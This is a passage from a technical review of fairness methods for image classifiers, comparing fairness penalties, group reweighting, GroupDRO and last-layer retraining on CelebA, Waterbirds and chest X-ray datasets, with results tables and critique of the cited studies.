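The weakest step is the assumption that bias is zero when a network fits its training images perfectly. The formula defines bias on new images. If most copies of a network rely on the background, most of them will label the same waterbird on land as a landbird, and the formula counts that error as bias even though every copy fitted its own training set. The practical conclusion still holds, because the training errors do not show the difference between groups, whether it comes from bias or variance. But the remedy changes, because more images of the same kind reduce variance, while a shortcut can persist in a much larger dataset with the same proportions.

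The argument also applies only to penalties that a perfect classifier would satisfy. A demographic-parity penalty can remain above zero even when the model fits the training set perfectly, so it can keep influencing the model until training ends.

### How a worse classifier can score as fairer

Many papers report smaller gaps after using accuracy-based penalties, even though these penalties seem to have little to act on. Zietlow and colleagues attribute this to the fairness measures used. Random guessing satisfies equalised odds, so a method can improve its score by moving closer to random guessing.

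If the invented bird classifier decided by coin toss on a random half of the images, its accuracy on waterbirds would fall from 95% to 72.5% on water and from 60% to 55% on land. Its accuracy on landbirds would fall from 99% to 74.5% on land and from 70% to 60% on water. All four groups would be worse off, but the equalised-odds violation would halve, from 0.64 to 0.32.

Training could have a similar effect in less obvious ways. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that penalties may add noise to the gradients, that synthetic training images may be unsuitable, or that training may stop too early. Noisy gradients are plausible for rare groups such as CelebA's blond men, because many random batches contain none of them.

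These mechanisms are conjectures. The variance argument explains why a penalty might fail to help, but it does not imply that any group will be worse off, so that part of the claim depends on the experiments.

### Seven methods on CelebA

Zietlow and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50 networks to recognise attributes such as smiling, grey hair and eyeglasses. Their two groups were men and women, as CelebA's annotators perceived them. They averaged the results over 13 attributes whose label quality does not depend on gender.

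The existing methods came with different code and settings, so Zietlow and colleagues compared each one with its own baseline, an ordinary model from the same set-up. FairMixup, for example, used a smaller network and larger images. For every model, they took the point in training at which the worse-off group's accuracy was highest, which shows each method at its best for that group.

Domain-discriminative training treats each combination of attribute and gender as a separate class, and domain-independent training gives each gender its own output layer. The adversarial method is meant to remove gender from the features. GAN balancing adds synthetic images produced by a generative adversarial network. FairMixup penalises changes in the prediction along a path that blends images from the two groups. The plain fairness penalty is the squared difference between the two groups' mean predictions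 on positive images.

| Method | Better-off group's accuracy (%) | Worse-off group's accuracy (%) | Difference in true positive rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 93.66 → 93.35 | 89.52 → 89.06 | 15.20 → 7.67 |
| Domain-discriminative | 93.66 → 93.69 | 89.52 → 89.39 | 15.20 → 15.08 |
| Domain-independent | 93.66 → 93.04 | 89.52 → 88.93 | 15.20 → 9.56 |
| Adversarial | 93.66 → 93.15 | 89.52 → 88.08 | 15.20 → 18.87 |
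| GAN balancing | 94.46 → 94.03 | 90.14 → 89.85 | 12.54 → 9.11 |
| Fairness penalty | 94.46 → 94.42 | 90.14 → 87.86 | 12.54 → 3.77 |
| FairMixup | 93.85 → 90.42 | 91.44 → 86.36 | 7.97 → 3.58 |

All seven methods lowered the worse-off group's accuracy. Six also lowered the better-off group's accuracy, though the fairness penalty did so only very slightly. Domain-discriminative training left it about the same.

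The fairness penalty cut the difference in true positive rates, the measure it targets, by more than two thirds, but it did so by lowering both rates, from 73.9% and 61.3% to 56.1% and 52.3%. The worse-off group lost 2.3 points of accuracy and the better-off group lost almost nothing, so the accuracy gap widened from 4.3 to 6.6 points. When Zietlow and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, the worse-off group's accuracy fell as the difference in true positive rates shrank.

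The worse-off group lost more accuracy than the better-off group under five of the seven methods. This does not quite match the summary of the figures, in which the better-off group loses more.

Not every method lowered the true positive rates of both groups. Reweighting raised the lower rate from 57.1% to 59.7% but reduced the higher one from 72.3% to 67.4%. Domain-independent training raised both rates, to 66.1% and 75.6%. Accuracy still fell, presumably because false positives also increased. A developer who cares mainly about missed cases might accept that trade-off.

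### Synthetic images and a real trade-off

If variance causes the gap, the remedy is to make the network generalise better, especially on the worse-off group. More varied training data should help, and Zietlow and colleagues tried to generate some. Their method, g-SMOTE, uses a GAN that can turn a photograph into a vector and back. It takes a photograph's vector, finds nearby vectors with the same label, picks a few of them at random, and draws a new point from the region they enclose. The GAN turns that point into a new face, which receives the same label.

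In the adaptive version, the program measures each group's accuracy on held-out images after each training step and adds synthetic images from the group with the lowest accuracy to the training pool. Using held-out images is in line with the argument that this group cannot be identified from training errors.

With men and women as the groups, adaptive g-SMOTE raised the worse-off group's accuracy only slightly, from 90.14% to 90.36%, and left the better-off group's almost unchanged. The difference in true positive rates grew from 12.5 to 14.3 points. In a separate comparison, RandAugment, a standard augmentation method that randomly alters the real training images, raised worst-group accuracy more, from 89.15% to 90.17%, and g-SMOTE added only another 0.16 points. Both results fit the idea that better generalisation helps the worse-off group.

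Zietlow and colleagues found a trade-off when they split each gender by whether the person had the attribute, which gave four groups. These results are averages over 32 attributes.

| Training images | Method | Average accuracy | Lowest group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.65% | 62.16% |
| 10,000 | g-SMOTE | 85.16% | 63.54% |
| 10,000 | Adaptive g-SMOTE | 84.91% | 64.36% |
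| 160,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.37% | 61.74% |
| 160,000 | g-SMOTE | 87.27% | 61.84% |
| 160,000 | Adaptive g-SMOTE | 85.77% | 68.06% |

On the full dataset, the lowest group gained 6.3 points and average accuracy fell by 1.6. The gap in true positive rates between men and women shrank from 22.0 to 12.3 points. This is the classic trade-off between the average and the worst-off group, and it occurred in the same kind of large network where Zietlow and colleagues say it usually doesn't appear.

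The table is also evidence against variance as the full explanation. Using sixteen times as many real photographs raised average accuracy by 1.7 points but did not improve accuracy on the lowest group. If variance were that group's main problem, so much more data should have helped. A systematic bias towards the common answer is a likelier cause. When few men have blond hair, a network can raise its average accuracy by rarely predicting "blond" for men, but it then misclassifies more of the men who are blond.

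Untargeted synthetic images made no difference on the full dataset either, so the gain there came from targeting the extra images at the worst group. Showing real photographs of that group more often might have worked as well, but the comparison didn't include this.

### A gap between men and women on chest X-rays

A year earlier, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, found that fairness penalties failed on medical images. They fine-tuned a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, to detect five conditions in chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. They used about 179,000 images for training and 45,000 for validation, and tested on 234 images that radiologists had labelled.

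Their equal-loss penalty is the absolute difference between the average losses for men and women. They also tried an equalised-odds penalty and a demographic-parity penalty. The gap below is the absolute difference in AUC between men and women, calculated for each of the five conditions and then averaged, so it can be larger than the difference between the men's and women's average AUCs.

| Model | Training gap | Validation AUC: men, women | Validation gap | Test AUC: men, women | Test gap |
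|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.002 | 0.753, 0.753 | 0.007 | 0.816, 0.781 | 0.047 |
| Equal-loss penalty | 0.003 | 0.769, 0.770 | 0.005 | 0.847, 0.843 | 0.028 |
| Equalised-odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.739, 0.742 | 0.007 | 0.786, 0.761 | 0.087 |
| Demographic-parity penalty | 0.004 | 0.731, 0.731 | 0.011 | 0.817, 0.765 | 0.076 |

Cherepanova and colleagues interpret the test column as showing that fairness holds in training but disappears on new patients, and that two of the penalties make the unfairness worse. The training gap was near zero without any penalty, so the penalties had little to correct.

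But 234 images are too few to support the rest. Only about 105 of them show women. If 15 of those women had a given condition, an AUC of 0.8 for women would have a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than most of the differences in the column. Taking absolute values adds to the problem because random error then appears as a gap even where none exists. On the validation set, which has almost 200 times as many images, the gap never exceeded 0.011. The two sets were also labeled differently, since software extracted the validation labels from radiologists' reports.

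The validation columns give better evidence on whether every group loses. The equalised-odds and demographic-parity penalties lowered validation AUC for both sexes by one to two points, while the equal-loss penalty raised it for both by more than one and a half points. The equal-loss penalty also lowered average training AUC from about 0.95 to 0.91, which suggests that it worked mainly by keeping the network from overfitting.

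The same thing happened in their experiments on face recognition, in which a network matches a new photograph to the most similar reference photograph. A mild equal-loss penalty cut training accuracy from 97.7% to 79.7% for men and from 94.7% to 80.2% for women. On people who were not in the training data, accuracy rose slightly, from 93.2% to 93.4% for men and from 88.6% to 89.1% for women. A penalty six times as strong reduced accuracy on new people to 7.1% for men and 5.9% for women, narrowing the gap to 1.2 points from 4.6 without a penalty.

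Computing the penalty on held-out images may not solve the problem. Cherepanova and colleagues tried it with all three penalties and again found larger test gaps than under ordinary fine-tuning, from 0.054 to 0.091. These figures come from the same small test set, so they are limited evidence. A plausible reason for the larger gaps is that the network also trains on the held-out images once they supply the penalty's gradient, so it can overfit them. Adaptive g-SMOTE avoids this by using held-out images only to choose which group gets more data.

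### Fairer by sex, less fair by age

The equal-loss penalty had the smallest test gap between the sexes. It narrowed the gap most for consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung), from 0.088 to 0.016. Most of that change came from a drop in men's AUC, from 0.896 to 0.835, while women's rose from 0.808 to 0.819. Meanwhile, the differences between age groups grew.

Cherepanova and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. A penalty on the gap between men and women does not limit differences within each sex. Suppose four groups are the same size, and a classifier is right on 90% of young men, old men and young women but only 70% of old women. Its accuracy is then 90% for men and 80% for women. A new classifier that scores 95% on the young and 65% on the old of both sexes has 80% accuracy for both men and women, but it widens the age gap from 10 points to 30. Large networks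 may be prone to this because similar images lie close together in their features, so moving the boundary between classes tends to change the predictions for a whole cluster, such as older patients.

The age comparison is weak evidence on its own because it divides the same 234 images more finely. Face recognition provides stronger evidence. Cherepanova and colleagues trained a network to separate women's faces from one another by a wider margin than men's. On new photographs of people in the training set, the gap between the sexes fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points. Dark-skinned people appeared in 6.3% of the photographs that the change turned from right to wrong and 3.8% of those it turned from wrong to right. On a separate collection with race labels, accuracy fell by 4.6 points for Asian faces and 2.6 for Indian faces.

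Even the gain for women did not carry over to people outside the training set. On those people, women's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 85.7% and men's from 94.9% to 93.8%, so the gap nearly doubled, to 8.1 points.

A developer can apply the penalty to several attributes at once, or to their combinations, but each combination has fewer images, so its average loss is harder to estimate.

### What happens when a network cannot fit its training images

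If the variance argument is right, a penalty should work in a network too small to fit its training data and stop working in a larger one. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2022) tested this on CelebA by training the same type of network at different widths. The penalty, MinDiff, compares the network's output distributions for blond men and blond women. Only networks with at least about 11 channels in the first block could fit the training set.

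At width 5, the penalty reduced the difference in miss rates between blond men and blond women from 48.8 to 37.1 points. At width 64, the difference was 42.5 points without the penalty and 41.6 with it, a change within the margin of error. In the larger networks, the difference on the training images reached zero after about 20,000 steps, after which the penalty had no effect. Average error rose slightly with the penalty at both widths, even at width 5, where the penalty reduced the difference in miss rates.

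The penalty became effective again when Veldanda and colleagues kept the training loss away from zero. They tried early stopping, a penalty on large weights, and flooding, which reverses the gradient whenever the loss drops below a chosen level. To compare models, they set separate decision thresholds for men and women so that the miss rates differed by no more than 10 points, then measured the average error. At width 64, the error was 5.8% for the ordinary network, 6.1% with the penalty alone, and 4.7% with the penalty plus either early stopping or flooding. The penalty seems to have contributed to this improvement beyond the effect of early stopping, because raising λ from 0.5 to 1.5 with early stopping in place lowered the error from 5.5% to 4.7%.

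Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved a related result for linear classifiers. In their model, each example contains a core feature μ_c, which is tied to the label in the same way everywhere, a spurious feature μ_s, and random noise of size σ. A number θ between −1 and 1 sets how the spurious feature relates to the label, and it differs between groups. A classifier with weights w has the error

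err(θ) = Q((w·μ_c + θ w·μ_s) / (σ‖w‖))

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. If w·μ_s is at least as large as w·μ_c, and both are positive, some value of θ makes the numerator zero. The classifier then does no better than a coin toss on a group with that θ.

Wald and colleagues show that in some settings with far more dimensions than training examples, any classifier that fits every training example by some margin almost certainly ends up in this position. This holds however the classifier is trained, so adding a penalty does not help. The weights are in effect a weighted sum of the training examples, and fitting all of the larger group's examples brings that group's spurious feature into the sum. In the same settings, a method that does not fit every example can find a classifier that works for all values of θ. Real datasets need not resemble these settings.

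Their alternative trains one classifier per group, then learns two numbers that determine how to combine the outputs. The penalty applies only at this second stage, which has too few parameters to overfit. They tested it on Waterbirds with fixed features from a pretrained ResNet-18. A penalty on a single classifier stopped working at about 1,000 features, when the classifier could fit the whole training set. The two-stage version reduced the difference in miss rates by an average of 20%, regardless of the number of features. Others drop the penalty altogether and retrain the last layer on balanced data.

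The amount of data for each group matters, as does the size of the network. *FRAPPE (2023)* applied MinDiff to the Adult census records. The gap in false positive rates stayed low on both training and test data when group labels were plentiful, but when only a thousandth of the records had them, the training gap vanished while the test gap kept growing. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that some penalties doubled the difference between training and test unfairness, compared with ordinary training, on a small set of criminal records. With 2,500 records, drawing half of each batch from each group cut one penalty's demographic-parity gap on test data from 0.026 to 0.003. Both studies used tables of personal records, so they support the mechanism but don't test it on images.

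### Noisy labels, few trainable weights and newer models

If perfect fitting were the whole explanation, penalties should do better on data that a network does not fit perfectly. Chest X-rays are a useful test because their labels are often wrong. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) asked a radiologist to check 1,200 reports that software had labelled "No Finding", and the label was right for 64.1% of them. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained DenseNet-121 and stopped training early based on validation results, which limits how much the network can memorise these errors.

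Zhang and colleagues tested three penalties that push the network towards equalised odds, starting from a baseline that already sampled the groups equally. As they increased the penalty strength, no measure of overall performance improved for any group, and any gain in recall came with a loss of specificity (the share of negative cases classified correctly). At high strengths, the gaps between groups closed, but AUC fell substantially for every group. The study's test sets were far larger than 234 images, which makes this the strongest evidence that penalties can harm every group.

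It also fits poorly with the variance argument, since early stopping should have left something for the penalties to act on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some groups may be harder to diagnose, such as older patients with several illnesses. If better training cannot raise accuracy for those patients, a penalty can equalise the groups only by discarding information that helps the others. The labels were also least reliable for patients over 80, so label errors may account for part of the measured gap.

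Training fewer weights is another way to limit overfitting, but it may not be enough on small datasets. In Veldanda and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, a final layer trained on 400 features computed from a fixed pretrained network could fit every training image. A ViT-Base produces more than 400 features, and LoRA trains far more weights than a final layer has, so training either a final layer on a ViT-Base or LoRA could plausibly fit Waterbirds perfectly. CelebA is much larger, and a final layer alone almost certainly cannot fit all of its labels.

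These direct tests of the argument date from 2021 and 2022 and use ResNets and DenseNets. Results from 2026 on pretrained transformers show that fairness penalties don't always make every group worse. When Tang and colleagues added a penalty to the training of a frozen ViT's adapters, average accuracy at recognising smiles rose, so at least one group must have improved. FairEnc's results with CLIP were mixed. Newer evaluations have begun to check directly whether groups lose accuracy, and the 2026 benchmark by Tan and colleagues requires that no group have a higher error than under the baseline.

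## The view that balanced data and last-layer retraining work better than penalties

A fairness penalty discourages differences between groups, but training can shrink a difference by doing worse on the better-off group instead of better on the worse-off one. Many researchers prefer to target the worst-off group directly, either by minimising its loss or by showing the network more of its images. Often they also keep the learned features fixed and retrain only the final layer. On Waterbirds and CelebA, such methods have raised worst-group accuracy by tens of percentage points, though some of the best results combine them with a penalty.

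### Training on the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO. It replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

An earlier version of the method picked out the worst group afresh at every step, which could make training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a weight q_g and adjust it gradually. One training step goes as follows:

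1. Compute the average loss L_g of each group in the current batch.
2. Multiply each group's weight by an amount that grows with its loss: q_g ← q_g × exp(ηL_g), where η is a small step size.
3. Divide the weights by their total, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Update the network with the gradient of the weighted loss, Σ_g q_g L_g.

If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.1 and 0.9, then with η = 0.01 the weight of the group with the higher loss reaches 0.69 after 100 steps and 0.98 after 500. If the other group's loss became larger, the weights would start to move back. The extra arithmetic adds less than 5% to the training time.

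GroupDRO's group weights can't be negative, because an exponential is always positive. Raising the better-off group's loss therefore never lowers the GroupDRO objective, as it can with a strong variance penalty. But if that group's weight is close to zero, training does little to keep its loss low until it becomes the worst-performing group.

With two groups, the worst loss can also be written as

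max(L_a, L_b) = (L_a + L_b)/2 + |L_a − L_b|/2

GroupDRO is then the same as balancing the groups and penalizing the absolute difference between their losses, with the penalty just strong enough to reduce the lower-loss group's weight to zero. A stronger penalty would make that weight negative.

GroupDRO shares the penalties' main weakness, which is that it stops affecting training once the network fits every training image. With ordinary settings, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9% but left it at 41.1% on CelebA, the same as ordinary fine-tuning. When a strong penalty on the size of the network's weights kept the training loss from approaching zero, GroupDRO reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA.

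Even then, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is its number of training images and C is a constant the developer tunes. At C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training still emphasizes the small group after its measured loss has fallen to the level of the larger group's. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose again, to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

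They also compared GroupDRO with a simpler method that draws images from every group equally often. For this comparison, they searched over more settings for all three methods and stopped training at the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images.

| Training method | Waterbirds: average, worst group | CelebA: average, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 97.0%, 63.7% | 94.9%, 47.8% |
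| Equal sampling of groups | 95.1%, 88.0% | 92.9%, 83.3% |
| GroupDRO | 93.5%, 91.4% | 92.9%, 88.9% |

Equal sampling alone produced more than 85% of the gain in worst-group accuracy on both datasets. GroupDRO's further lead of 5.6 points on CelebA amounts to about ten photographs if the worst group is the 180 blond men in the test set. There is still a theoretical reason to expect some lead, because neural networks may have no fixed set of group weights that gives the same result as GroupDRO, although such weights always exist for simple models with a convex loss.

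### Subsetting, upsampling and upweighting

Equal sampling is one of three common ways to balance data. LaBonte and colleagues compared all three, balancing classes instead of groups so that training needed no group labels.

Subsetting randomly discards images from the larger classes until every class is the size of the smallest. Upsampling keeps every image but draws the classes equally often, so images from a small class are drawn repeatedly. Upweighting draws images at their natural rate and multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes, which is 3.31 on Waterbirds and 5.71 on CelebA. Upsampling and upweighting give the same gradient on average.

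LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2, a recent convolutional network, until it fitted the training data almost completely, which on CelebA took about three times as many steps as usual. With both upsampling and upweighting, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training and ended up no better than without balancing. They believe the network overfitted the smallest group in the smaller class. Balancing makes each photograph of a blond person count 5.71 times as much as a photograph of anyone else, and only 1,387 of the blond photographs show men, few enough for a large network to memorise. Stopping training early, at the right time, seems to prevent the collapse, which would explain why equal sampling did so well for Sagawa and colleagues.

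In the master's thesis *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, Zhang (2025) used group labels to balance the four groups and still saw a similar collapse on CelebA with both methods. When all four groups appear equally often, the network sees each image of a blond man about 52 times as often as each image of a non-blond woman.

Subsetting avoids this repetition, but whether it helps depends on which classes contain the rare groups. On CelebA, it removes only people who are not blond, so all 1,387 blond men stay and their share of the training images rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. The larger class contains men and women in nearly equal numbers, so removing images from it doesn't make either group rare. On Waterbirds, the larger class, landbirds, has its own rare group, the 184 landbirds on water. Subsetting leaves about 56 of them, and worst-group accuracy falls.

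LaBonte and colleagues proposed a mixture to get the advantages of both. A developer first removes images until the classes reach a milder ratio, such as 2:1, and then upsamples the smaller class to balance them. On Waterbirds, a 2:1 mixture keeps about 111 landbirds on water and draws each waterbird only twice as often as each landbird. It reached 81.1% worst-group accuracy, higher than all three simpler methods. On CelebA, the mixture made the collapse less severe but did not beat subsetting, which reached 74.1%. These figures are well below those of GroupDRO. The networks and the length of training differ, but a gap is expected because only a twentieth of waterbirds are on land even after the classes are balanced.

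### Why a new last layer can be enough

Last-layer retraining on group-balanced data goes by the name deep feature reweighting, or DFR. It fits the new final layer, w, to held-out images with group labels:

min_w (1/G) Σ_g L_g(w) + γ‖w‖²

Each of the G groups counts equally, and γ limits the size of the weights. The new layer is a logistic regression, which is quick to fit. DFR's published worst-group accuracy with a ResNet-50 is 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, about the same as GroupDRO's. DFR needs group labels only for the held-out images.

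The usual explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning learns the relevant features but gives them too little weight in the final layer. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested this on CelebA in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*. Their ordinary ResNet-18 classified 94.6% of test images correctly, but only 26.8% of those in the worst group, blond men. They cut the hair out of 29,300 photographs, pasted it onto a grey background, and retrained the last layer on 428 of these pictures, 107 from each group. On the remaining pictures, worst-group accuracy was 86.3%. A network that had learned its features from balanced data did slightly worse, at 82.7%. The ordinary network had therefore learned to represent hair colour, even though its original last layer misclassified most blond men.

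Researchers disagree about where the improvement comes from. In a thesis drawing on *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), Zhang found that ordinary fine-tuning on all the data, with the best choice of class balancing, matches last-layer retraining on class-balanced held-out images. Zhang also tested two more technical explanations, based on the geometry of the features and the margin between the classes, but the results supported neither. Zhang concluded that last-layer retraining works because the held-out data have a better balance of groups.

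Group balance alone can't explain how well last-layer retraining works, however. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a group-balanced last layer to the same fixed set of features twice, once using training images and once using validation images. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8% with training images and 92.5% with validation images. They attribute this to the tiny number of rare training images, and on CelebA, where the rarest group is larger, the gap was indeed only 1.8 points (87.6% against 89.4%). But CelebA's validation set still gave the slightly better result with just 182 blond men, against 1,387 in the training set. This is probably because the network had already fitted the training images, so their features looked cleaner than those of new images.

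### Separating the balance from the penalty

Mao and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison of balancing with penalties. They used an equalised-odds penalty with gender as the attribute, and measured the difference between men and women in true positive rates or false positive rates, whichever was larger.

| Method on CelebA | Weighted accuracy | Difference in training | Difference on test images |
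|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning with penalty | 0.914 | 0.000 | 0.499 |
| New last layer only | 0.913 | 0.308 | 0.327 |
| New last layer, balanced data | 0.908 | 0.100 | 0.207 |
| New last layer, penalty | 0.901 | 0.177 | 0.153 |
| New last layer, balanced data and penalty | 0.892 | 0.031 | 0.107 |

The penalty overfit in the top row, where the network met the fairness requirement perfectly in training but failed it badly on new photographs. When only the last layer was retrained, using balanced data and the penalty, the test difference fell to 0.107, but weighted accuracy also fell by 2.2 points. The table has no row for full fine-tuning without a penalty, so it doesn't show whether the penalty made the full network better or worse.

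Compared with a plain new last layer, balancing the data reduced the test difference by 0.120 and the penalty reduced it by 0.174, although this experiment is often read as a case for balancing. The balanced data also had the advantage of containing 1,569 blond men, while the unbalanced data had only 182. However, Mao and colleagues chose each method's settings by accuracy minus the difference, which favours methods with a penalty to tune.

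The contributions vary across settings. Mao and colleagues repeated the comparison with a network trained only on ImageNet. They also repeated it on UTKFace, where the task was to classify people as 35 and under or over 35.

| Difference on test images | Neither | Balanced data | Penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, network fine-tuned on CelebA | 0.327 | 0.207 | 0.153 | 0.107 |
| CelebA, ImageNet features | 0.412 | 0.114 | 0.302 | 0.062 |
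| UTKFace, network fine-tuned on UTKFace | 0.152 | 0.104 | 0.140 | 0.026 |

Balancing produced most of the improvement in the second and third rows, and the penalty alone helped very little on UTKFace. Combining the two gave the best result in every case.

The difference between groups can shrink even when every group is worse off, so Mao and colleagues' results for worst-group accuracy matter more. In these experiments, they replaced the penalty with the worst-group loss that GroupDRO minimises. Full fine-tuning with this loss reached only 39.3% on CelebA's worst group. Training a new last layer reached 59.8% with neither balanced data nor the worst-group loss, 73.2% with balanced data alone, 71.7% with the loss alone and 80.3% with both. The worst group did gain, and combining the two methods again worked better than using either alone.

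The experiments support last-layer retraining more clearly than they support giving up penalties. A penalty that was useless when the whole network was trained worked when only one layer was trained. The last layer may not be special. Mao and colleagues tried the penalty and balanced data while training one block of the network at a time, and found that training any block except the input layer avoided the overfitting, with an early block usually doing best.

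### GroupDRO across the whole network

In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 in three ways. They then fitted an ordinary last layer to each network's features, so any difference in results had to come from the features.

| Full fine-tuning method | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA |
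|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.6% | 39.6% |
| GroupDRO | 73.8% | 47.0% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 46.6% | 36.4% |

In Octadion and colleagues' experiments, GroupDRO helped on both datasets, by 22 and 7 points, while equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. This seems to contradict Sagawa and colleagues, who got most of their gain from equal sampling. But Octadion and colleagues kept the final epoch of every run without checking whether an earlier one was better, and upsampling tends to fail without that check.

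Differences in training also make the comparison less reliable. GroupDRO ran with a different optimiser from the other two methods and with weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and on Waterbirds it trained for 20 epochs instead of 10. GroupDRO depends on strong regularisation, so part of its lead may come from these settings. The baseline was also low. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds here was close to the 72.6% published for an ordinary ResNet-50, while published figures for GroupDRO are around 91%.

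Last-layer retraining did better in the same study. On features from a ResNet-50 with ordinary fine-tuning, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 51.0% to 81.2% on Waterbirds and from 41.6% to 85.1% on CelebA. These results come from a larger comparison of five last-layer methods on four pretrained networks. Octadion and colleagues excluded 33 of the 200 runs from their main analysis because worst-group accuracy fell below a minimum they had set for each method. They excluded all of one reweighting method's CelebA results, so averages over the remaining runs make these methods look more dependable than they are. The DFR figures above include every run.

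Their main finding concerns classifiers that can return a set of labels instead of just one. A threshold, calibrated on held-out images, determines how readily the classifier adds labels to the set, with the aim that the set contains the right label 90% of the time. When an ordinary last layer on CLIP features used one threshold for all groups, its sets contained the right label for 89% of Waterbirds images overall but only 51% of images of waterbirds on land. Using a separate threshold for each group raised the 51% to 85% without retraining.

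Across the training methods, the worst group's coverage varied by up to 36 points with a shared threshold and by no more than 2.4 points with separate thresholds. The fully fine-tuned networks showed the same pattern. However, separate thresholds made predictions less specific for waterbirds on land, where the average set grew from 1.08 to 1.28 of the two possible labels, so the classifier more often gave both. That may be acceptable when a person reviews the uncertain cases. Separate thresholds do not improve the accuracy of the classifier's single best guess, which still depended heavily on the training method.

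### Finding the groups without labels

GroupDRO needs a group label for every training image, and few real datasets have these labels. A common workaround is to train a deliberately bad classifier. If it relies on the background, the images it gets wrong will mostly be those with a mismatched background, and these can be treated as the rare groups.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, apply this idea to CLIP, with the image encoder frozen. In the first step, they encode the class names as text and remove those directions from the image features, which takes out much of what the features contain about the birds themselves. A linear classifier trained on the remainder has to lean on the background. In the second step, they sort the images of each class by whether this classifier was right or wrong, and train a new linear layer to predict the resulting groups. During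 training, each group's score s_g gets an offset that depends on the group's share of the data, π_g:

s_g + τ ln π_g

The constant τ is close to 1. If the inferred groups matched the real ones, the offset would be about −4.4 for waterbirds on land and −0.3 for landbirds on land. The layer has to learn a much higher score for the rare group to make up for its lower offset, and the offset is removed at prediction time. The last step adds up the weights of the groups within each class, leaving an ordinary classifier with one score per class.

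The inferred groups are rough. With the smaller of two CLIP models, the biased classifier caught 80.4% of the waterbirds on land in the training set, but only 44.3% of the images it flagged were waterbirds on land. Even so, worst-group accuracy was only slightly lower than with the true groups, at 84.3% against 86.8% on Waterbirds and 91.1% against 91.5% on CelebA. Removing the offset lowered it far more, to 54.4% on Waterbirds and 29.4% on CelebA.

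With the larger CLIP model, Zhu and colleagues compared their method with others that use true group labels.

| Method on CLIP ViT-L/14 | Group labels in training | Waterbirds: average, worst group | CelebA: average, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary last layer | No | 97.6%, 65.9% | 94.7%, 28.3% |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | No | 94.6%, 87.2% | 91.0%, 90.4% |
| DFR | Yes | 97.8%, 89.7% | 90.8%, 85.6% |
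| GroupDRO | Yes | 96.4%, 90.8% | 91.2%, 88.3% |

All three methods greatly improved worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, each lowered average accuracy by three to four points, but on Waterbirds, DFR did not lower it.

ProME, the method of Wang and colleagues, infers groups while it fine-tunes the whole network. After a few epochs of ordinary training, it averages the features of each class into a prototype. It then scores each image by how much closer its features are to its own class's prototype than to the other class's. A waterbird on land should score low, because its features still partly resemble those of landbirds. ProME splits the training set at the median score and continues training with two penalties, one of them on the variance of the two halves' losses. Finally, it fits a DFR layer to several saved versions of the network and keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy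 on validation images.

ProME reached worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, barely ahead of the published figures for DFR. Its most useful result is a comparison of training with and without the penalties. Before last-layer retraining, the penalties raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.0% to 78.9%. After retraining, they no longer helped, and accuracy was 90.3% with them and 90.7% without them.

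This is the best evidence that retraining can replace a penalty. It doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Mao and colleagues, whose penalty still helped on balanced data, because the penalties act in different places. ProME's penalties shape the features before the new layer exists, while Mao and colleagues' penalty shapes the new layer itself. ProME's penalties also compare two halves of the data that only loosely match the real groups.

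### The labels needed to choose a model

Critics object that most of these methods still depend on group labels. DFR and ProME fit their last layer to validation images with known groups. Project-Probe-Aggregate trains without group labels, but on Waterbirds and CelebA Zhu and colleagues chose the final model by its worst-group accuracy on validation images. Developers can't select a model this way if they don't know which groups the classifier fails on, and the selection can matter a great deal when a few extra epochs of upsampling are enough to ruin worst-group accuracy.

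One reply is that labelling a validation set takes much less work than labelling the training data. CelebA has 19,867 validation images and 162,770 training images. Fairness penalties usually need group labels for the training images, so they require more labelling, except where the groups are the classes.

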